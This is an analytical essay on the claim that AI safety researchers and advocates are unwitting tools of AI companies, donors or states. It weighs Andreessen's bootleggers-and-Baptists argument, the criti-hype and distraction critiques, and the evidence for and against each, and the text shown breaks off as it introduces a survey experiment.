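# The claim that AI safety researchers are unwitting tools of companies or governments

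## What the accusation says and the terms needed to judge it

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm, including through loss of human control, and how to prevent it. AI safety advocates campaign about the same dangers. Since 2023, critics have often said that both groups sincerely believe their warnings but are being used by someone with other aims. That could be an AI company that wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford, a rich donor, officials who want power over the technology, or a foreign government that wants its competitors to slow down. The usual term for a person used this way is "useful idiot". A legislator who accepts the accusation has a reason to dismiss the warnings without examining them, so it matters what critics are claiming and what would show it to be true.

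### The phrase "useful idiot"

The phrase "useful idiot" is older than its political meaning. Word Histories' *‘useful idiot’* (2021) gives an isolated example from 1864, in a London weekly's report on French politics. A voter had written to the deputy Émile Ollivier to complain that Ollivier had sided with the government, which gave him the excuse he wanted to explain himself to the whole country. The weekly called the voter one of "those useful idiots" found in every constituency. The voter was an opponent whose foolishness happened to help Ollivier, and nobody had duped him.

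The modern sense came out of Yugoslavia and Italy just after the Second World War. In October 1946 *Reader's Digest* printed an article by Bogdan Raditsa, a Croatian journalist and diplomat who had left Yugoslavia for New York. He wrote that the Yugoslav communists had a phrase, *koristne budale*, for "true democrats who consent to collaborate with them". He translated it as "useful innocents", though *budale* is closer to "fools", and added, "I was one of those Innocents." The democrats had joined a People's Front with the Communist Party, which then took over the positions of power one by one.

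"Useful idiot" appeared in English with this meaning on 6 April 1948, when the *San Francisco Examiner* reported that Mario Scelba, Italy's interior minister, had called the socialist leader Pietro Nenni the "No. 1 useful idiot" helping the communists gain control of Italy. *Useful Idiots, Koristne Budale, Useful Innocents, Useful Fools* (O'Toole, 2019), a notice of research for the website Quote Investigator, gives the same date for the first exact match.

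Many writers credit the phrase to Lenin, who died in 1924, but nobody has found it in his works. Popik, in *Useful Idiot*, quotes the *Yale Book of Quotations*, which concludes that the attribution "seems to be a myth", and a Library of Congress reference librarian who said in 1987 that the staff could not identify the phrase in Lenin's published writings. Fred Shapiro, the editor of the *Yale Book*, found the attribution in what appears to be a 1951 book on Italy. O'Toole (2014), in *USEFUL IDIOTS*, thought the find promising but still in need of checking. If the find holds up, someone had attributed the phrase to Lenin within about three years of Scelba's remark, and in the same Italian quarrel. Later users applied the phrase freely. In 1987 the American conservative Howard Phillips called Ronald Reagan a useful idiot for concluding a missile treaty with the Soviet Union.

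An accuser who calls someone a useful idiot rather than a liar accepts that the person is honest but denies that they have worked out the view for themselves, or that they have noticed whom it helps. Lying means knowingly saying something false, so a private message that contradicts the public one can expose it. A researcher can answer a charge of lying by resigning from a well-paid job or pointing to twenty years of saying the same thing, but neither does much to answer the charge of being a useful idiot. Some accusers even treat the researcher's protests as further evidence, which makes the theory self-sealing, meaning that evidence against it counts as evidence for it.

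People who use the phrase today tend to overlook that the useful innocents in Raditsa's story were right about democracy, though wrong about their allies. Raditsa advised American readers to be careful about whom they shared the task with, but never to give it up. So even in the original sense, proof that someone was a useful idiot did not show whether the cause was good.

### The people accused

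Safety researchers work in several kinds of institution. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) listed centres at universities such as Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, at companies such as DeepMind, and at non-profits. These categories change quickly. The paper listed OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI is now one of the largest AI companies. Governments have added institutes since 2023, beginning with Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute. Some researchers run experiments to find out whether AI models deceive their users, while others test new models for dangerous abilities or draft policy. Those on company safety teams are paid by the firms whose products they worry about.

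Advocates address the public. ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays popular YouTube creators to talk about the danger of AI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views. All the videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had together drawn just over 8,000.

People use the label "AI safety" loosely. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* says that the people who first used it meant the danger of extinction, and that factions with smaller concerns then took it over. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity.

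The field's gravest concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's future. Such a loss includes outcomes in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. The worry extends beyond safety specialists. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of the species.

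Much of the field's money comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers and donors who compared charities by how much good each dollar did. Part of the movement later turned to dangers that could kill everyone, notably AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors who back AI safety spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and other work over the past decade. Many safety researchers have no tie to the movement, which also includes many people who work on malaria or farm animals.

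### Four claims in one accusation

A remark such as "AI safety is a front for big tech" can contain any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

- The benefit claim: some company, donor or state gains from warnings about AI. The evidence concerns consequences, such as sales, market share, budgets or the wording of a law. Nobody's intentions come into it.
- The use claim: the party who gains deliberately funds, spreads or exploits the warnings. This takes evidence of conduct and intent, for example payments, internal messages or lobbying records.
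- The manufacture claim: the warnings exist only because that party produced them. Here the evidence is historical. Who gave the warning first, and do people with no connection to the party give it too?
- The falsity claim: the warnings are untrue. Only evidence about AI can settle this, meaning what the systems can do, how they behave and how well people can control them.

Critics differ in how far down this list they go. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, makes only a benefit claim, suggesting in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* that doomers "could be unintentionally aiding big tech firms". Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a use claim in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril writes that cigarette companies in the 1950s answered unwelcome science by calling for more research, whereas the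 AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks". Ball makes a manufacture claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which calls the destruction of humanity by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself".

A case from outside AI shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. In 2001 the hygiene researcher Valerie Curtis was promoting a partnership between public health bodies and soap makers to persuade people in Ghana and the Indian state of Kerala to wash their hands. Curtis (2001) openly listed what the makers stood to gain. "Soap volume" was at the top of the list, with an estimate that India's consumption of toilet soap would rise 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7 million tonnes a year, if 70% of the population washed their hands with soap twice a day.

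So the benefit claim was true of handwashing campaigns, and so was the use claim. Unilever's soap brand Lifebuoy was a founding partner of Global Handwashing Day, and the World Economic Forum (2018) counted Lifebuoy among the company's fastest-growing brands since it took up its hygiene mission. Hindustan Unilever, the Indian subsidiary, credits the handwashing campaigns with contributing to "a large increase in brand power". Early critics included the India Resource Center, a campaign group that questioned the objectivity of the research behind the Kerala project and pointed to the subsidiary's own marketing plan, which put the cost of extending the project to four states at 41 million US dollars.

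The manufacture claim still fails. Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in Vienna disinfecting their hands in 1847, decades before Lifebuoy soap went on sale. The soap makers also didn't have to plant the idea among health researchers. Curtis, Garbrah-Aidoo and Scott (2007), in *Ethics in public health research*, describe a partnership that sought the companies' marketing skills because public health had too few of its own.

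The medical evidence contradicts the falsity claim. *Cost-effectiveness and benefit-cost analyses of promoting handwashing with soap* (Ross, Bath and colleagues, 2026) reports that promoting handwashing with soap cuts the risk of diarrhoea by 30% and of respiratory infections by 17%. Results vary between trials, and one in Spanish childcare centres found only a 6% reduction in respiratory infections, which was not statistically significant. We can judge whether handwashing works from trial results, favourable or not, but not from Unilever's sales figures.

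The example establishes only a possibility. Other industries, such as tobacco, have spread profitable falsehoods. Nobody can run a randomised trial of human extinction, so anyone trying to establish or refute the falsity claim about AI has to argue from less direct evidence than the doctors had.

### Judging a belief by where it came from

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false. For example, Sachs and Sidibe wrote in *Global Handwashing Day in the Time of Ebola* that the world had known for at least 150 years how much hygiene matters to public health. Myriam Sidibe worked for Unilever as head of social mission for Lifebuoy, a soap brand. The claim is true, and a reader who rejected it because of her job would be committing the genetic fallacy.

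*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes the same step in recent attacks on AI safety, where critics trace the money and conclude that the concerns have no basis in reality. The money may well support a benefit claim or a use claim, but neither would show that the concerns are false.

When readers cannot check a technical claim, the speaker's financial interest is still a good reason to trust it less and to look for someone without a stake. Johnston agrees that the well-funded groups behind AI risk messages deserve scepticism, like any powerful interest. But nearly everyone in this debate has a stake. Yampolskiy makes the opposite complaint, that people in the AI industry who play down the risk have careers and stock options that depend on unobstructed development. An interest alone cannot refute a view, because then the warning about AI risk and its denial would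 both be false, which is impossible.

### The alleged users

AI companies are the first of the four suspected parties. Alexander, who rejects the whole idea, describes the motives that critics attribute to them. One is hype, since saying a product could kill everyone makes it sound powerful and helps sell it. Another is distraction, because news coverage of extinction takes space away from problems such as plagiarism and water use. Alexander says regulatory capture is the most popular explanation.

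Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence makes a rule or regulator serve the industry's interest against the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971. He argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Wei, Ezell and colleagues set two conditions for capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*: the policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have brought it about. A law that suits a large company and also protects the public is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad law that no company sought. Campaigners and profiteers can also back the same rule for different reasons, a pattern that the economist Bruce Yandle named "Bootleggers and Baptists".

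Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. In ten of the interviews, the experts mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence policymakers through scholars. This is about as close as the research literature comes to the useful-idiot charge. Yet most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, while the popular accusation is that companies want strict rules to keep rivals out. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) likewise found that "Regulation stifles innovation" is among the arguments most often used to justify capture. Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at that point. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, especially those from companies that would profit if people believed them.

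Accusers also suspect donors, mainly those who fund effective altruism (EA). Johnston reports charges of a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign" on behalf of left-wing or globalist agendas.

Accusations against domestic officials come mostly from the American right. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens AI safety experts to the specialists who worked against online disinformation. It describes "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who exploit their government ties to become overseers of the technology. This makes the experts willing partners, and so much less innocent than the term "useful idiot" implies. In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, Dragu (2026) asks whether the warnings about AI are an excuse for global control. The article appeared in *The New American*, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society.

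Critics who say a foreign state is using AI safety researchers usually mean China. *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats* (Greenfield, 2026) cites an AI safety event that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol with Chinese professors who had taken part in their country's AI governance. It also cites a Chinese researcher's endorsement of a statement by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. These examples show contact, but a claim that Beijing is using the researchers would need evidence that the Chinese government paid for the warnings, directed them or set out to exploit them.

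## Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay on sincere believers and profiteers

Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, gave the accusation its fullest early statement in June 2023. He had co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, argues in nearly 7,000 words that AI will improve almost everything people care about and that the fear of it is a moral panic. He wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

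A month earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke the licences. Companies usually resist regulation, and Andreessen used Bruce Yandle's model of bootleggers and Baptists to explain why Altman would ask for it.

### Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalls joining a federal council in 1976 and reviewing proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

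He decided that he had misunderstood what regulators, companies and workers wanted. Regulators like rules that are simple to enforce, leave little room for mistakes and keep legislators happy. Companies and workers want protection from competition, new technology and losses. One rule can satisfy all of them while the public believes its only purpose is the public good.

Yandle's example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it removes their legal competitors for a day. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, points out that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get the ban passed. A legislator can hardly justify a bill to voters by saying it helps smugglers, so he can say instead that it honours the Sabbath. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and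 Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), writes that the bootleggers "grease the political machinery" with some of their expected proceeds, and that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough alone.

The profiteers tend to shape the details of a rule because those details determine their profit. Some Baptists might like a ban on drinking on Sundays, but the bootleggers would lose their customers, so they back only a ban on selling. Yandle's best illustration is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because new plants could no longer avoid the expense by buying cleaner coal from the West. Yandle lists other features that suggest profiteers influenced a rule, such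 as stricter limits for new plants than for old ones and exemptions for firms already in business.

### Andreessen's version

Andreessen moves the story from Sunday closing to national Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. His "Baptists" are people who believe that AI threatens human existence, and he considers them sincere ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His "Bootleggers" are chief executives who would make more money in a government-approved cartel, protected from startups and open-source developers. He says the Bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

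He repeated the charge on a podcast that summer, saying that big companies wanted a market that nobody could enter without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate*, reports that a spokesperson for Andreessen's firm declined to say which companies he meant, and notes that Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

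Yandle's Baptists get the Sunday bar closures they wanted, and he writes that "both parties gain", so they are not dupes. Andreessen's Baptists are left wondering where their reform went wrong. This change turns a theory of political coalitions into a version of the useful-idiot charge. Andreessen adds a use claim to the benefit claim when he writes that even Baptists who are right "are used as cover by manipulative and venal Bootleggers". He does not make the manufacture claim, and instead traces the fear of AI to the Prometheus myth, *Frankenstein* and a long series of panics about new technology, most of them older than any AI company.

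### From sincere believers to paid ones

Andreessen blurs this distinction directly after drawing it. He writes that "a cynic would suggest" some apparent Baptists are also Bootleggers, namely those whom universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay "to attack AI". He adds that anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger". Later he says in his own voice that some of the Baptists are Bootleggers. His evidence is that "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist" and "AI risk researcher" are now professions. He writes that the people in them "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

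"Bootlegger" now means something different from what Yandle meant by it. His Bootlegger profits from the rule itself, because it hampers his competitors. A university researcher who warns about AI has no AI product to sell, so a licensing law would not bring her customers. She does benefit if people keep worrying about AI, but so does anyone who studies a hazard for a living, and such a person could easily be sincere. If a salary is enough to make someone a Bootlegger, hardly anyone who works on the subject full time can count as a Baptist.

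The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen cited as examples of people paid to attack AI. It led to researchers who already worked at Stanford and had studied both the benefits and the dangers of AI, finding many benefits and some causes for concern. Jacobs called Andreessen's description of this work "a plain old lie". The link can't establish that Andreessen intended to deceive, but his description was certainly wrong.

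### What the model predicts and what it leaves open

Yandle's model predicts that a rule with both moral appeal and commercial beneficiaries is more likely to pass and to last, and that its details will suit the beneficiaries. Testing this on AI would require checking whether a particular bill's costs fall harder on newcomers than on established firms, and finding out who asked for the clauses that cause the difference. Andreessen did no such test, and his essay cites no bill, lobbying record or internal message to support the claim that profiteers use sincere believers.

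Altman's licensing proposal was the best evidence available to Andreessen, since a licence is a textbook barrier to entry. Yandle later applied his model to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He argued that a sheltered market could give OpenAI a first-mover advantage while it helped set the standards for everyone else, and he noted that Microsoft and Google had also welcomed regulation. He was more careful about motives than Andreessen, describing Altman both as a Baptist whose appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" and as a "potential bootlegger".

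The model cannot show whether the danger behind a rule is real. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. Lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had its own land, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, up 81% from a year earlier. Yandle adds that the company hired biologists to search for owl habitat on land it didn't own. Weyerhaeuser fit the role of bootlegger perfectly, but finding out whether the owl was in danger still required counting owls.

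The same reasoning applies to people who oppose regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory by another regulatory economist, extends the theory to a period of deregulation. It finds the pattern universal, though the moral arguments that win change from one administration to the next. Some people oppose AI licensing because they sincerely care about free speech or open software. Investors whose startups would have to pay for compliance also oppose it. Andreessen's firm is among those investors, and it has since put money into political campaigns over AI.

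### Whether the Dodd-Frank example holds

Andreessen's main evidence that Bootleggers win comes from banking. He writes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the Baptists wanted laws to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", meaning so large that the government would have to rescue them. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but he says the big banks co-opted it and are now "much, much larger".

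Andreessen is right about the size of the big banks. Fortune (2013) reported that the five largest American banks held 42% of all bank loans, up from 38% before the financial crisis. JPMorgan Chase, the largest, had assets of $4.56 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global (2025).

Their chief executives also saw an advantage in the rules. The Washington Examiner's *Goldman and JPMorgan sit safely behind the walls of Dodd-Frank* (2015) quotes Lloyd Blankfein of Goldman Sachs, who said while the bill was before Congress that his bank would be "among the biggest beneficiaries of reform". Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan reportedly spoke in 2013 of a "bigger moat" around his bank. The article also cites a Harvard study in which small community banks lost about 6% of their market share in the four years before mid-2010 and 12% in the years after.

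The claim that the banks co-opted the law is weaker. The break-up that Andreessen's Baptists wanted was a separate proposal, an amendment by Senators Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman. Calhoun's *Wall Street Reform* (2010) explains that it would have capped the share of insured deposits and liabilities that any one institution could hold. The Senate rejected it by 61 votes to 33 and passed its version of Dodd-Frank two weeks later. Opponents, including the banking committee's chairman, Christopher Dodd, said openly that size alone was no cause for concern, according to a news report quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. So the supporters of a break-up lost a recorded vote and were not tricked into believing that Dodd-Frank would break up the banks. Kaufman thought the bill inadequate and voted for it anyway, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Dodd-Frank*.

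The big banks also didn't behave like bootleggers who had got their Sunday law. Dodd-Frank pushed the largest banks to hold more capital against bad loans and trades. Fortune (2017) quotes Blankfein: "Left to our own devices, we wouldn't hold as much capital as we're holding." Fortune (2015) cites a report that Dimon was a key player in an industry effort to roll back a provision on derivatives trading. Roughly, the big banks seem to have gained on their smaller rivals under a law they partly disliked.

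It is also unclear how much of the change the law caused. About 100 new banks a year opened in the United States between 1990 and 2008, but only about seven in total opened from 2009 to 2013. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation. A weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks, adds that its members' share of all financial assets fell from roughly 14% in 2010 to 11% in 2018 as other kinds of lender grew. The Forum has an obvious reason to prefer that measure, but the drop complicates the claim that the largest banks are a protected cartel.

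Andreessen complains that the law left the big banks intact, which is a complaint about weak regulation. Someone who accepts his whole account could as easily ask for stricter AI rules that exempt small firms as for no rules.

### Andreessen's arguments and the replies

Right after the banking example, Andreessen writes that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that the arguments of both groups deserve consideration "on their merits". Many who later repeated the accusation left this part out. Andreessen then considers five risks. He rejects four, including mass unemployment, and accepts that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things.

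Andreessen argues that AI won't cause human extinction because it is "math – code – computers" and did not evolve through a struggle for survival, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. He calls the opposing view unscientific because its holders don't say what would falsify it, and describes it as "a conspiracy theory about math and code". He says the view is so extreme that he will question their motives after all. He suggests that AI's builders confess guilt to boast of their importance, that people who warn about AI professionally do it for the pay, and that the movement has become a cult.

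"Conspiracy theory" is an odd name for the fear that AI could escape human control, because a conspiracy theory alleges a secret plan among people and this fear doesn't depend on one. Andreessen's own story about chief executives who hide behind naive reformers is closer to a conspiracy theory.

Jacobs sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he complains that Andreessen "just called names" on the question. This is an overstatement. Andreessen also argued, well or badly, that AI lacks goals because it never evolved, and he developed that argument later that month in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, mostly agreed with him but asked what testable hypothesis supported Andreessen's position. Andreessen asked in reply whether today's systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring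 themselves emperor of earth". When Thompson later asked what could change his mind, Andreessen suggested an AI that built its own chip plants or hired a hitman to kill him. These events would be observable, so he does meet his own demand for a test, but anyone who waited for them would learn of the danger very late. In April 2026 he was still dismissing both utopians and doomers as "too optimistic about the pace of change", as a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises his view.

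Other replies questioned Andreessen's own motives. TIME reported that his firm had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, with investments in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Disconnect noted that the firm had been among the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before that market collapsed. Jacobs observed that Andreessen earns more as AI succeeds, and that he "doesn't pause even once to inquire into his own motives". By the standard Andreessen set for salaried researchers, readers should discount his essay too.

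Andreessen's investments don't make his argument wrong, just as a salary doesn't make a researcher's argument wrong. They also gave him conflicting incentives, since they included a stake in OpenAI, which would presumably have belonged to the cartel he warned about. The week after the essay appeared, Point Nine, another venture firm that invests in AI startups, published a rejoinder. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agreed "100%" with Andreessen about the benefits of AI but objected to what he said next.

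## Critics who call extinction warnings hype and distraction

Andreessen wrote that fear of AI would hold back a technology that could save the world, but many critics of the AI industry believe the fear is good for business. Most of them are scholars of AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour. They tend to regard human extinction by AI as science fiction, and they believe a researcher who warns about it gives free publicity to the companies that build AI.

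Critics think the warnings help those companies by serving as advertising and by distracting from present harms, two of the motives Alexander listed. They often make both points together, but either could be true without the other. The effects of advertising should appear in investment and sales, and those of distraction in news coverage, budgets and laws.

### Criti-hype and the charge of advertising

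Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, invented the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims about a technology and turns them into fears. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) was mostly glad that so many people were writing about technology's problems, but complained that some were spreading the hype they meant to attack. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg wants investors to believe that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who accuses Meta of building a "mind-control ray" supports his sales pitch, whether or not the technology works. Such a critic is more like the French voter of 1864, an opponent whose complaint happened to help, than like someone a company has duped.

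Vinsel's claim is about who benefits. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his idea to AI but changed it, saying that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". That description fits a chief executive who talks up the danger of his own product better than it fits a university researcher, who is closer to the person Vinsel had in mind.

Vinsel has also criticised scholars who share his politics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 follow-up about progressive academics who decry the harms of technology but choose to study the latest hyped inventions, which aren't yet hurting anyone because few people use them. If he is right, scholars can neglect present harms even without extinction warnings to distract them.

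The charge that warnings about AI are advertising is older than ChatGPT, and early critics aimed it mainly at Elon Musk. A 2023 survey of AI risk scepticism by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cites a 2017 article that treated his warnings as a tactic in the race to build AI, because he kept developing it himself. It also cites a 2020 article that accused him of faking dread to help Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that "the conspiracy ultimately falls flat" because Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the earlier accusation, in 2015.

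These dates prove little, because a donation can come before an accusation and still be good publicity. It would be more useful to know whether Musk's warnings came before his business interests in AI. He founded Neuralink in 2016, so the donation was probably not an advertisement for it. But in 2015 his car company, Tesla, was already developing self-driving software, and that December he helped to found OpenAI. The survey is more persuasive about AI safety non-profits, which one critic had called scams. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that it would be odd to raise money from the public by picking "an extremely niche, sometimes unintuitive subject" and researching it for years. Their argument is weaker now that rich donors have taken up the cause.

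### The pause letter

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy offered Musk's $10 million gift as evidence of his sincerity. The money went to the research programme of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), so it also tied him to the group behind the most disputed warning of 2023. In March of that year, FLI published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models.

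Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose paper was cited in the letter calling for an AI pause, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of "so-called AI" already exist and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a passage in which they agree with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but say that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow these proposals.

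One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said the letter asserted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which notes that the Musk Foundation is a major donor. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, an AI company. In June 2023 Timnit Gebru went further and called talk of existential risk a diversion tactic by people who had invested heavily in AI companies, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). That accusation of deliberate use may be fair to some investors, but it doesn't explain why people without such investments signed the letter.

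The letter was an odd advertisement, because a company that wants to sell its next model gains little from a campaign to stop it from training one. A pause would have suited a latecomer better, and Musk, who signed the letter, founded the rival company xAI that same year. If the letter served a commercial interest, it was probably that of a competitor who needed time to catch up, whereas critics who call the letter advertising describe a benefit to the whole industry.

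### An inventory of who gains

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, give the fullest list of what companies might gain from talk of existential risk. They wrote the paper to calm the dispute between the ethics and safety camps rather than to support either side. Talk of extinction, they write, makes a company's technology sound sophisticated, helps it recruit and encourages investment. It lets executives dominate the policy debate because they seem to be the only people who understand the danger. It can also lead to red tape that smaller competitors can't afford, and it lets companies call for regulation of future systems while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance. Media companies gain too, because doom attracts readers and pessimists tend to sound clever.

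Bristow and colleagues conclude from this that well-meaning academics and campaigners "can be unintentionally promoting corporate interests" when they talk about existential risk. This is a polite version of the charge that such people are useful idiots. Bristow and colleagues cite only one reference for it, which they withhold, along with several others, because the topic is sensitive. Elsewhere, they say people disagree about whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk. They therefore present the conclusion only as a possibility, and readers cannot check whether the evidence supports a stronger claim.

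Two of the listed gains also conflict: a company could get either one from a particular bill, but would struggle to get both. A law that covers only systems capable of causing a catastrophe would leave "lesser" technologies alone, as described in the inventory. But the burden would fall mostly on the few large companies that build the most powerful systems, and small competitors would escape it.

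Bristow and colleagues better explain why the camps distrust each other. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while ethics scholars generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Bristow and colleagues trace several later disputes to this disagreement, including how to divide resources and how far to assume the other side is acting in good faith.

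Whether extinction warnings are a "distraction" also depends on whether the danger is serious. Time spent on a negligible danger is wasted even if no company benefits, whereas legislators who discuss a serious one are doing their job, and any benefit to a company is a side effect. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and contrasted it with "actual risks", which assumes that the extinction warnings are false. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, takes the view that a large enough disaster deserves attention even when it seems unlikely. Critics who call the warnings a distraction without first settling whether the extinction risk is serious have to show that attention to it reduces attention to other dangers.

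### The distraction argument premise by premise

The worry that extinction stories crowd out other subjects predates the pause letter. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, found that some experts thought stories about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) were important but might distract from pressing issues. One said that such stories are easy to tell, but that this doesn't mean superintelligence is "actually where the greatest risk lies".

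Swoboda and colleagues complained that critics had made the distraction argument mainly in opinion pieces and interviews, so they wrote it out as premises. The first premise says that talk about existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
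- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The other premise is that if talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from those harms.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that the warnings caused this growth, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk. Tobacco and energy executives gained their influence while playing risks down, so wealth and power seem to explain executives'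 influence better than warnings of doom do.

The evidence on corporate framing is weaker. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in early 2024, the company's chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so Google did not ignore that present harm. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the American securities regulator that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted people to talk about the dangers of AI would have little reason to impose such restrictions. Politicians have also acted on present harms. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

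Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction argument "largely unsupported". They add that search trends show steady or growing interest in AI ethics, and that organisations in that field still receive funding. Deliberate distraction would also be a risky plan for a company, because frightened legislators might regulate its current products too. They concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves little.

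One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, the group that published the pause letter, which is a reason to look for gaps, and there are a few. As they present it, the argument needs all four effects, but a real critic could rely on just one. ChatGPT may explain most of the investment boom, but the warnings could also have contributed to a lesser degree. And a list of laws about present harms doesn't show how many more there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction.

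### The survey experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

The best direct test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

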